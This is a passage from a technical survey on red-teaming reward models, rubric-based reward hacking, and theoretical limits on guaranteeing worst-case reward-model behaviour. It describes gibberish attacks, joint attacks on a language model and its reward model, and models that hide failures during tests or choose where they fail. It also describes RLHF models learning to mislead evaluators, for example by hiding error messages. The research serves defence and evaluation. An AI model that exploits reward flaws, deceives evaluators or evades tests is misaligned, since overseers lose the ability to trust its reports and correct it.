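The responses were often obviously defective. Each reward model had its own weak points, and attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. Human judges found that two simpler methods succeeded in only 13% to 24% of cases. The human results are rough because they come from 50 examples per method, but they show how much the measured failure rate can depend on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a tester who relied on Llama 405B would have missed most of the failures that people recognised.

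Bukharin and colleagues repaired smaller reward models that they had trained themselves. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the repair. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Accuracy on the public benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a held-out test would barely have shown the difference. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

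A search that depends on disagreement will miss responses that both reward models overrate, as well as text that the attacker would never write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extended the search beyond readable language, using only the reward model's scores. Its main target ranked first on RewardBench 2. Two versions of the attack each produced 800 outputs for 100 prompts. The reward model scored this gibberish above the language model GPT-5's answers to the same prompts in 97.6% of cases for one version and in all cases for the other. Random gibberish scored low and never beat the GPT-5 answers, so a random test of strange inputs would have suggested that the reward model handled them well.

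Zhang and colleagues found similar failures in a second reward model but did not test a repair. Their attack also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from ordinary text, so the result shows that large errors exist, but not that normal training would reach them.

### Failures of a language model and its reward model together

An error in a reward model does most damage when the language model in training is likely to exploit it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both models at once. A third model writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from fixed lists, then writes a harmful and a safe response to each. *ARES* checks whether the language model gives a harmful answer and whether the reward model gives harmful text a high score. If both happen, training will not correct the behaviour. Combinations that expose a failure become more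 likely in later requests.

In the first search, 63.5% of the requests exposed a weakness. Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model before using it to train the language model, because training against the faulty one could reinforce the same behaviour. After this training, a second search succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

The repair also raised the language model's share of safe responses on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, from 75% to 95%. The share was 88% after training on a general safety dataset more than twice as large, and also 88% when the program chose its combinations uniformly instead of favouring successful ones. However, the repaired model wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7% before the repair.

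The experiments used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The search covers only single text requests built from its own lists, and a language model judges which answers are harmful. In a sample of 100, three security researchers agreed with this judge on all the answers it had labeled safe and on 96% of those it had labeled unsafe. This is good evidence that the judge is accurate on this kind of request, but Liang and colleagues warn that the judge may miss new or subtle harms.

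### Attacks on rubrics

Engineers sometimes replace a reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the response meets. This reward can fail because the language model misjudges a criterion or because the list is flawed. For example, if the only criterion for a question about the capital of France is that the response names Paris, a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

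*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes by comparing the checker used in training with three strong judges from different model families. Better checkers greatly reduced failures from the first cause but did not eliminate those from the second. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in that study, a rubric-based judge preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. It also reports that about 90% of the rubric weight was for things a response should include, and very little was for things it should avoid. The trained model's responses became more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

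*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric, and the program accepts the revision only if the defective response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no revision.

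The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Yang and colleagues also tried asking the attacker to describe possible defects without writing a response. Accuracy was then only 71.7%, probably because some of the defects were not real and the revisions penalised good responses. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria. Language models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

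### Whether the repairs held

A repair can fix the failures that a search found but leave similar ones in place. The best check is to attack the repaired reward function again, preferably with a method that wasn't used in the repair. The three repair studies approximate this check in different ways.

| Study | Same search after the repair | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | no success after two rounds | longer training before the language model got worse |
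| Liang and colleagues | success fell from 63.5% to 4.3% | 95% safe responses on HarmBench, up from 75% |
| Yang and colleagues | fewer successful attacks in later rounds | 77.1% accuracy on ordinary pairs, up from 70.1% |

Repeating the search after a repair shows whether the repair covers new examples of the same kind of failure. It is weaker evidence about other kinds, because engineers used the search's results to make the repair. Suppose a reward model has ten flaws and a search can find eight of them. After engineers repair those eight, the same search finds nothing, but the two flaws it cannot detect remain. Reusing a held-out test set causes a similar problem.

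HarmBench is the closest of these checks to an independent attack, since its requests did not come from the search. But it tests the language model's answers, which can be safe even if the reward model still has errors that further training might exploit. Longer stable training is more direct evidence about the reward model because it optimises against that model, but it covers only the outputs the optimiser explored in those runs.

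### What a search proves

A confirmed failure gives a lower bound on the worst case. If a search finds a route on which the delivery robot's regret is 199 points, its worst-case regret is at least 199. In the more successful attack by Zhang and colleagues, the reward model gave the gibberish an average of 43.8 points and the GPT-5 answers an average of 17.5. A person would prefer the GPT-5 answers, so the reward model's comparison must be wrong by at least 26.3 points for some pair. That figure is a lower bound on the largest error, but it is a lower bound on regret only if a policy trained on the reward model would produce the gibberish.

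If a search finds no large errors but has not covered every case, it can bound the worst-case error only with a further assumption, such as that the error changes slowly between similar cases. Suppose the error in a route's score depends only on the time on ice, from 0 to 20 minutes, and changes by at most 10 points per minute. A tester checks the score at every second minute and finds no error above 1 point. Every possible time is within a minute of one she checked, so no error can exceed 11 points. No one has proven a usefully small bound of this kind for a neural reward model that scores arbitrary text. Some proposals try to make the model reveal its own failures, which requires different assumptions.

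An empty search can still be evidence that a flaw is absent. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the reward function has a flaw of a specified kind, such as any route with a regret above 100 points. Let s be the probability that the search would find such a flaw if there were one. If a person checks every reported failure, so that there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

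With p = 0.5 and s = 0.8, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. The search has cut the probability of a flaw by two thirds, but one chance in six is still high if the flaw could cause a disaster. If the tester had started with p = 0.9, an empty search would leave a probability of 0.64.

Running the search again may not help. If each run misses a flaw independently of the others, a second empty search reduces the probability from 0.17 to about 0.04. If the search always finds the same 80% of possible flaws and never the rest, the probability stays at 0.17. Searches that use the same second reward model or the same lists of topics are likely to miss many of the same flaws, so a different method is usually more useful than another run.

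### Planting known flaws

The calculation depends heavily on s, which testers rarely know. They can estimate it by planting flaws in a reward function and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, the estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If the prior probability of a flaw is 0.5 and a search of the real reward function finds nothing, the probability falls to between about 0.05 and 0.30. Even if the search finds all 20 planted flaws, s could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, which would leave a probability of 0.12.

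Some tools for this already exist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that gives a language-model judge known biases, so researchers can watch how a model in training comes to exploit them. The paper also includes an automated method for detecting this exploitation. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests a contest in which one team builds a flawed reward model and another tries to find the flaw. Researchers ran a similar contest in 2025 with a policy that one team had deliberately misaligned.

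Having a separate team plant the flaws makes the estimate more credible, because the searchers cannot tune their method to flaws they planted themselves. But someone still has to think of each planted flaw, and natural ones may be harder to find. If the search finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones, the probability that a natural flaw exists after an empty search is 0.38 instead of 0.17.

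## Guarantees for models whose inner workings cannot be inspected

The guarantees for chosen questions in the earlier sections are proved by bounding how fast the answers shrink a candidate set. A neural reward model gives predictions, but nobody can read such a set from its weights. In *Active Learning for Opaque, Powerful Predictors*, first published on 3 January 2016, Paul Christiano asked whether chosen questions can still give a worst-case guarantee for such a model, and left the problem open.

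### One human answer a day

The essay concerns a program that predicts how a person would answer questions, not a reward function. Each day the program predicts the person's answers to N = 100,000 questions. The person has time to answer only one of them, and the program learns from that answer. A day is bad if any of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable. The problem is to choose which question the person answers so that few days are bad.

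Christiano measures errors by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the person's actual answer. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit and a probability of 25% costs 2 bits. He makes two main assumptions:

1. There is a "good-enough" predictor whose predictions are all acceptable. Any other predictor is acceptable on a given day if its expected log loss over that day's questions is less than 1 bit higher.
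2. Over any sequence of answers, the program's total log loss is at most R = 10 bits higher than that of the good-enough predictor.

A program that averages many hypotheses meets the second assumption if the good-enough predictor has at least 1/1,024 of the weight. The average then gives any sequence of answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good-enough predictor gives it, so its total log loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits higher. The questions come from the same distribution every day. A solution has to work even if the program's errors are as harmful as possible.

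The problem carries over to reward functions if each question is how a person would rate a particular response, which makes the program a reward model. The rule for bad days fits well, because one overrated response can be enough to mislead an optimiser that picks the best of 100,000 responses by predicted rating. The assumption of a fixed distribution fits only if the responses come from a frozen language model, because training the model on the predicted ratings changes what it writes.

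### A million bad days or a thousand

On a bad day, the program's expected loss over all the questions is at least 1 bit higher than the good-enough predictor's. A question picked at random therefore accounts for at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The total cannot exceed 10 bits, so random questions allow up to about

N × R = 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000

bad days, or more than 2,700 years of them. (This count ignores days on which the program does better than the good-enough predictor, which would allow it more losses on other days.)

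Christiano believes that no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, the smaller of 2^R and N. His example is a set of equally likely hypotheses that each make one unusual prediction. Suppose there are 1,024 and only one is right. An answer to one of the unusual questions rules out a single hypothesis, unless it confirms the right one. If the tester reaches the right hypothesis last, she has had about 1,000 bad days. Picking at random from the day's 100,000 questions would take 100,000 days on average to reach the right hypothesis. Christiano would be happy with a limit of 2^R, or any limit that does not grow with N.

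### With an explicit list of candidates

Suppose the tester has eight candidate predictors, one of which is always right, and every question has a yes-or-no answer. She uses the majority's prediction. The table shows how many candidates remain after the person answers.

| Split among the candidates | Left if the majority is right | Left if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 2 | 6 | 2 |
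| 7 to 1 | 7 | 1 |

If eight candidates split evenly, four remain whichever answer the person gives. Each error on a question that the person answers removes at least half of the candidates, so there can be at most three such errors, or ten when starting with 1,024 candidates. Computer scientists call this the halving algorithm. The ellipsoid method of Amin and colleagues applies a similar idea to a continuous set of reward functions.

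A day can also go badly because of a question the person never saw. A tester with a list of candidates can detect this danger. If all the candidates, including the right one, agree on every question, the day is good. If they disagree anywhere, she asks the question they disagree on most, and the answer rules out at least one candidate. With eight candidates, there can therefore be at most seven bad days, and with 1,024, at most 1,023. According to Christiano, standard techniques give a limit of about 1,000 even when the hypotheses only state probabilities, provided that at least a thousandth of them are about as good as the good-enough predictor.

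A program can avoid all errors if people can answer every contested question before it acts. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes one such framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which the program answers only where all plausible candidates agree. At the time, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of candidates, such as short lists or linear functions with few dimensions. They also require one candidate to be correct. In a version that relaxes this requirement, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

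Asking about disagreements also carries a risk. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, considers the case where some candidates are malicious. A malicious candidate could deliberately disagree about a strange question so that the program asks a person about it and the answer does harm. The reply suggests asking only about contested questions that come up in ordinary use or that a weak search can find.

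A group of neural networks trained on the same data is also a list, but nothing guarantees that any of them is right about situations missing from that data.

### Why an opaque model cannot name its own errors

A tester without a list of questions could ask the program to predict which question it will answer badly. If its answer to that question is bad, the program learns from the correction. If the answer is good but the program would have failed on another question, its prediction was wrong and it can learn from that error instead, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

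Christiano explains that this doesn't work as it stands because the tester needs to know the gap between the program's loss and the good-enough predictor's loss, but sees only the program's loss.

Suppose the delivery robot's program has to answer the same 100,000 questions every day, each with four possible answers. All but one are matters of taste, such as which of four tunes the robot should play at a particular door. The remaining question is what to do at a lake with thin ice, where anyone would tell the robot to go round. A good-enough predictor can predict the answer about the lake without seeing the person's choice, but it has to learn each tune from the person. The program gives every answer to every question a probability of 25% until it has seen the person's choice.

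| Question | Program's loss | Good-enough predictor's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tune | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The lake | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The program's total loss is 2 bits higher than the good-enough predictor's, within the 10 bits allowed. But its probabilities are the same for all 100,000 questions, so a tester who relies on them reaches the lake after about 50,000 days on average. Checking what the program would predict tomorrow if given an answer today does not help either, because it predicts that a single answer would settle whichever question was asked. So with only the two numbered assumptions, no rule based on the program's probabilities can give a limit independent of N. An explicit list would solve the problem at once if its candidates made confident, differing predictions about the lake and no confident predictions about tunes.

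Christiano is willing to assume more, for instance that the good-enough predictor can identify which questions the program will answer badly. The predictor would then pick out the question about the lake. If the program's loss were within 10 bits of the predictor's on this task too, the program would give that question a probability of at least 1/1,024. A tester who drew one question a day from the program's own predictions would reach it after about 1,000 days on average, which is the limit he hoped for. It is difficult to train the program to make such predictions because, once the person has answered, the program has lost 2 bits whether the question was about the lake or a tune, so nobody can label which one it answered badly.

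An adversary may also choose where errors occur. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, a companion post, Christiano imagines a program that assigns 50% probability to the intended model of the world and 50% to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation run by an adversary. The two hypotheses differ only in a few situations, which the adversary has chosen. A human's answer to a question about any of these situations would rule out the simulation, but if they make up one question in 100,000, asking one random question a day would take 100,000 days on average to reach one. He calls such errors exotic and argues that worst-case guarantees are worth seeking even without them.

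### Questions that depend on other questions

Christiano was especially interested in a harder version, in which questions form a tree. In his example, a person wants to know how many 100-bit primes there are, so they ask the program how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11. Each of those questions leads to two more. The tree has one question for every string of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in total.

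Nobody will ever ask most of the questions in the tree, but an error deep in it can still affect the answer at the top. Suppose the program would give an absurdly high count for primes that begin with 100100. If it can predict that it would do so, it will raise its count for 10010, then for 1001, and so on up to the original question. A person who judges a long plan by the predicted ratings of its parts faces the same problem.

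The limit for random questions, N × R, is useless here because N is astronomically large. A limit of 2^R would still be about 1,000. However, this version seemed to Christiano harder to state precisely and much harder to solve.

### Searching for a bad context

Some later work avoids the hidden gap by assuming that a tester can recognise a failure when she sees one. *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model that behaves well in a context A but would behave badly in a related context B, and in some sense knows this. The task is to produce B from A. For a reward model, B could be a response that it badly overrates, and a person could confirm the error.

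Under this assumption, a bad context is easy to confirm, but no method could reliably find one when Irving and colleagues wrote. They expected a solution to need access to the model's internal activations. They also acknowledged that a model may encode the fact that a bad context exists without being able to construct it. For example, a model could misbehave only when given a particular password, and store only a scrambled version that lets it recognise the password but not reconstruct it.

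Another difficulty is that almost any language model will produce bad text if someone optimises the input hard enough. A reader of the post cited research in which controlling a single input vector was enough to dictate about 124 output tokens (words or parts of words) half the time. Such an input is weak evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs. Restricting the search to plausible inputs might help, but Irving and colleagues had no full definition of a bad context that excludes these attacks.

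### Estimating failures that nobody has found

A tester may be able to estimate how likely a failure is without finding an input that causes it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) assumes a known distribution of inputs and a detector that recognises most catastrophic outputs. Suppose the detector responds only if an output is extreme in 20 directions at once, and each of the 20 features that cause this is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends heavily on independence, because if all 20 features had the same cause, the probability would be 1%.

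*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that each model would produce with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per model and input distribution. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

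One type of method searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them, much as active testing does with importance weights. Another records the model's internal activations, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both types did better than random sampling, and the search methods did best.

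However, search cannot work in every case. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of the probability of any given output, about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

More recent results weaken the case for search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of one in a million might become six steps of one in ten. When over- and underestimates counted about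 equally, this method beat all the others on two of the models and tied with the recombination method on the third. The recombination method tended to overestimate, and it did better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty.

There are also theorems for some networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. For a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, this method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 units per layer, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer. But these were simple networks with random weights, and the theorem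 covers the average over those weights, so it does not bound the error for a particular trained network.

None of these methods gives a proven upper limit on the failure rate of a trained language model. An accurate estimate, like the result of a random test, would apply only to the stated distribution of inputs.

The detector is harder to build for reward functions, because a program cannot recognise an overrated response as easily as a particular token. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model's output could define the event, but that model's mistakes would then carry over into the estimate.

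### Proofs from an untrusted learner

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) applies this to machine learning, using Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff's definition of PAC (probably approximately correct) verification. The prover supplies a model. If the prover is honest, the verifier should accept a model whose average error is within ε of the best in a stated class, and there should be only a small chance that a dishonest prover gets it to accept a model whose error exceeds that bound.

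A random test is enough to measure the supplied model's own error. Showing that no other model in the class does much better is harder, and the prover can help with this. For certain classes of yes-or-no functions, the 2024 paper constructs protocols that improve on learning without a prover. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) relates the problem to identity testing, the task of checking whether samples come from a stated distribution.

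PAC verification therefore certifies something close to what Christiano's tester cannot observe, the gap between a model and a good one, but only on average. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the guarantee is relative to a given distribution and class of models. In Christiano's problem, a total gap of 1 bit over 100,000 questions can ruin a day, so the average gap would have to be below 0.00001 bits per question. Even for a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18 billion randomly sampled labels to measure an average that precisely.

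### When the model controls where it fails

Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue before a judge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects it to provide proofs that a system answers correctly in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases, if researchers can solve its remaining theoretical problems. The institute is concerned that an advanced model might control where the failures occur, whereas standard learning theory treats them as randomly distributed.

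Suppose a guarantee limits a system's error rate to ε = 1%, and 20 of its 10,000 answers decide something important. If failures occur at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong. If the system fails selectively on those answers, all 20 can be wrong with an overall error rate of only 0.2%, which is still within the guarantee. To rule out even one failure among the 10,000 answers, ε would have to be below 0.01%.

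Optimising for high scores from a frozen reward model can have the same effect as deliberately choosing the model's errors, as in the proofs of Fluri and colleagues.

UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single output determines the result. This helps if the system fails at random across repeated attempts, but if it fails every time on the same important question, the average is wrong too. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, UK AISI asks whether developers can keep the error rate at ε after deployment, and whether they can restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. One idea is to apply continued-training methods to candidate actions before the system carries any out. Another is to let the system decline questions when it is unsure, though the overseer then learns less about the difficult cases.

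The Alignment Research Center is more hopeful about detecting deliberate failures. It argues that a model that hides bad behaviour during tests will occasionally mistake a test for real use. On a broad enough distribution of inputs, the model's probability of catastrophe should then be much higher than an honest model's, even if no search finds an example. This helps only if the probability estimates are accurate enough to show the difference.

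### What would settle the question

A positive answer to Christiano's problem would be a method of choosing questions and a proof that the number of bad days depends only on R. The lake example shows that the proof would need to assume a link between the hidden gap and something a tester can observe. Access to the model's internal activations might provide such a link, because a network could represent the lake differently from the tunes even while giving the same probabilities for both.

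An impossibility result would have to show that, for every method of choosing questions, some predictor within R bits of a good-enough one has a number of bad days that grows with N. To be convincing, it should hold even if the good-enough predictor knows where the failing one will fail, and even if the tester can read the weights. If such a result held, testers would need an explicit candidate set or a narrower class of models to get a worst-case guarantee. Christiano asked for results of both kinds and suggested starting with idealised predictors that can reason about themselves. If even those cannot solve the problem, weaker ones are unlikely to.

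A limit of 2^R would still allow about 1,000 bad days. That may be acceptable if people can undo the system's mistakes. If one bad day would be a disaster, the system has to ask before it acts, as in KWIK learning, or someone has to prove a limit on how much harm a single error can do. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on such a limit.

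## Human errors on deliberately chosen questions

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that people answer correctly, or that their mistakes are limited in total. This assumption is harder to meet when questions are chosen deliberately, because questions that separate the remaining reward functions often involve options that are nearly equally good, and questions that expose rare failures often involve situations nobody has seen before.

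### Near-ties

When the Bradley-Terry model includes a parameter β for a person's reliability, the probability of choosing the better of two options is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference between their true rewards. As Δ approaches zero, this probability approaches 50% for any finite β. The table uses β = 1 and shows how many independent answers make the majority right about 95% of the time.

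| Difference in reward | One answer is correct | Answers for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 108,000 |

Real people are also inconsistent on close questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again in 59% of the pairs where they had first called it slightly better, and in only 74% where they had called it much better. These figures are rough because they come from just 75 comparisons.

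### Mistakes in a binary search

A binary search over rewards produces near-ties because each task makes the options as close to equal as the agent's knowledge allows. In the earlier example, with a true reward of −0.3 and γ = 0.9, the difference in return between staying and leaving shrinks from about 3 points in the first task to about 0.03 in the seventh. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would answer all seven correctly about 5% of the time.

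Late mistakes do little harm. After a wrong answer, the search converges on the value it has just tested, so a mistake in the seventh task leaves the estimate off by only 0.011, compared with 0.31 for a mistake in the first task, even if every later answer is correct. To cover a mistake in the first task, the bound on regret would have to be about 6 points instead of 0.16.

People also make mistakes on easy questions. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all seven answers are right with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error per question to about 0.1%. The search then succeeds about 99% of the time and uses 35 questions.

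With 100 states, the person makes 700 choices, and five answers to each give only a 44% chance that every majority is right. Eleven answers to each, or 7,700 in total, raise this to 99.6%. A guarantee is therefore still possible when mistakes are independent, but it requires more answers and holds only with some probability.

### Mistakes that people share

Suppose instead that the 5% error rate comes from one question in twenty that everybody misjudges. The chance of success then stays at 70% with five answers per question, and collecting more answers doesn't raise it.

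Optimisation can create questions that people often judge wrongly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators misjudged 42.9% of a model's answers on a question-answering task before it was trained with a learned reward, and 58.5% afterwards. On programming tasks, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. If each evaluator independently had a 58.5% chance of misjudging an answer, a majority of five would be wrong about 66% of the time, so asking more people would make the result worse.

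Groups of people can also differ systematically. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on pairs of language-model responses. On 2,885 pairs, both crowdworkers gave the same label and so did both experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. More answers from either group would probably confirm that group's choice. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time.

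Jha also found that the groups disagreed about as often when the two language models differed greatly in quality as when they were closely matched. This suggests that near-ties don't explain all of the disagreement, although two particular responses can be close in quality even when one model is much better overall.

### When people see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees a partial record, forms a belief about what happened, and compares options by their expected return under that belief. Standard reward learning assumes that the person saw everything, so the learned reward function assigns high reward to behaviour that looks good in the record.

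Suppose the delivery robot's record shows only the delivery time. Townspeople think that a four-minute delivery crossed the ice with probability 10% and otherwise took a safe short cut. If the true k is −10, they value it at

0.1 × (−24) + 0.9 × (−4) = −6 points.

A ten-minute delivery by road is worth −10, so with β = 1 people choose the fast delivery about 98% of the time. The robot learns to cross the frozen bridge, which gives a regret of 14 points. Further comparisons only reinforce this behavior.

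Lang and colleagues consider the case where records depend only on what happened, without random noise. They prove that if the learner's optimal policies differ from the truly optimal ones, the learned policy makes people overestimate its results more than a truly optimal policy would, sacrifices true reward so that people underestimate its results less, or does both. In one of their examples, a software assistant hides error messages. In another, it fills the log with unwanted detail to show that an installation worked.

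A learner that knows what people believe can do better. If it knows the 10% figure, it can solve −4 + 0.1 × 2k = −6 and recover k = −10. If it wrongly assumes 20%, it gets k = −5 and still takes the road, but if it assumes 40%, it gets k = −2.5 and takes the bridge. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to bounded regret, provided that the answers would determine the return function up to a constant if the learner knew the correct beliefs.

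That condition can fail if the cost of the safe short cut is also unknown, because the answers then determine only a weighted average of the two costs, however many comparisons people make. Without a limit on the safe short cut's cost, k could take any value.

### When the learner misjudges people's options

A demonstration is evidence about a person's preferences only relative to the other things they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because he did not notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes he considered both will infer that he likes flashy packaging and high prices.

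They simulated such mismatches in small gridworlds with lava. The person chose the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch. In the worst kind, the robot's set included a better route that the person could not take and left out some routes that the person could take. Mean regret for this kind was 2.1 and the maximum was 24.7, while the maxima for the two most similar kinds were 1.2 and 1.6.

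In one such case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The other routes in the robot's set were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming too few. They assume that the person always picks the best available option. If the robot considers only some of those options, the person's choice is still the best among them under the true reward function, so the robot never rules that function out, though in the worst case it learns nothing. A robot that assumes too many options can rule out the true reward function and become certain of a wrong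 one.

The first recommendation is based on average results in random simulations, and the second is based on a worst-case proof. A tester who wants a worst-case guarantee should therefore prefer to assume too few options, even though she will need more demonstrations. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem, because the learner knows which two options the person saw.

### How accurate a model of the person must be

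Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in environments with continuous actions, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and still cause a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible squared error. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, a pattern they consider unlikely in practice.

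They also prove a more encouraging result. If both the person's choice probabilities and the model's satisfy a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, with constant c, then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model.

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2 in the reward weights. The average covers the states the person ordinarily visits. For deliberately chosen questions, the model must instead be accurate on those questions, where testers usually have little data to check it.

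*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that reward inference was much worse when the learner treated a person's consistent bias as random noise than when it knew about the bias. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes only random noise will conclude that the larger reward is not worth much.

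### Easy questions and informative questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They prove that volume removal, a popular method of choosing questions to eliminate as many candidates as possible, gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. Information gain gives that question its lowest score.

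A study compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first filtered out pairs that people were likely to find unclear, then chose the remaining pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. On a simulated walking task, they compared this with choosing by disagreement alone, using 100 human answers per run and three runs per method.

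| | Filter, then disagreement | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

Easier questions are not always better. In tests with a simulated person, choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear lowered the success rate from 78% to 61% on one robot task and from 68% to 49% on another. Mu and colleagues suggest that these questions were too similar to one another.

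By contrast, Zhao and Jun seek out near-ties. Their guarantee assumes that the model of noisy answers is correct. Suppose one response is better by 0.1 points, but people's bias towards long responses adds 0.2 points to the worse one. People will then choose the better response only 47.5% of the time, and collecting more labels will make the wrong ranking look more certain. A bias of 0.2 points can reverse only pairs that differ by less than that, so it is a bigger problem for a guarantee of correct ranking than for one that allows a small regret.

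An adversarial search can avoid close calls by looking for large errors. In simulated tests, Bukharin and colleagues found that an attack could appear to succeed by chance when the two responses were similar. They therefore counted a success only if the response scored above average under the target model and near the bottom under the simulated true reward. Such a failure has a wide margin that a question at the boundary between two candidates lacks, so a person can usually recognise it with confidence.

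### Agreement on hard cases

Recent work on reward models suggests that automated judges also struggle with hard cases. *VA-Judger* (2026) collected pairs of generated audio-video clips that were similar in overall quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human judgements on only 60% of 200 such pairs, so the developers paid for human labels on the hard pairs.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the correlation between one large reward model's scores and human scores fell from 0.25 on all 500 examples to 0.11 on the 65% with the most human disagreement. Part of this drop may come from noisier human scores, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect reward model.

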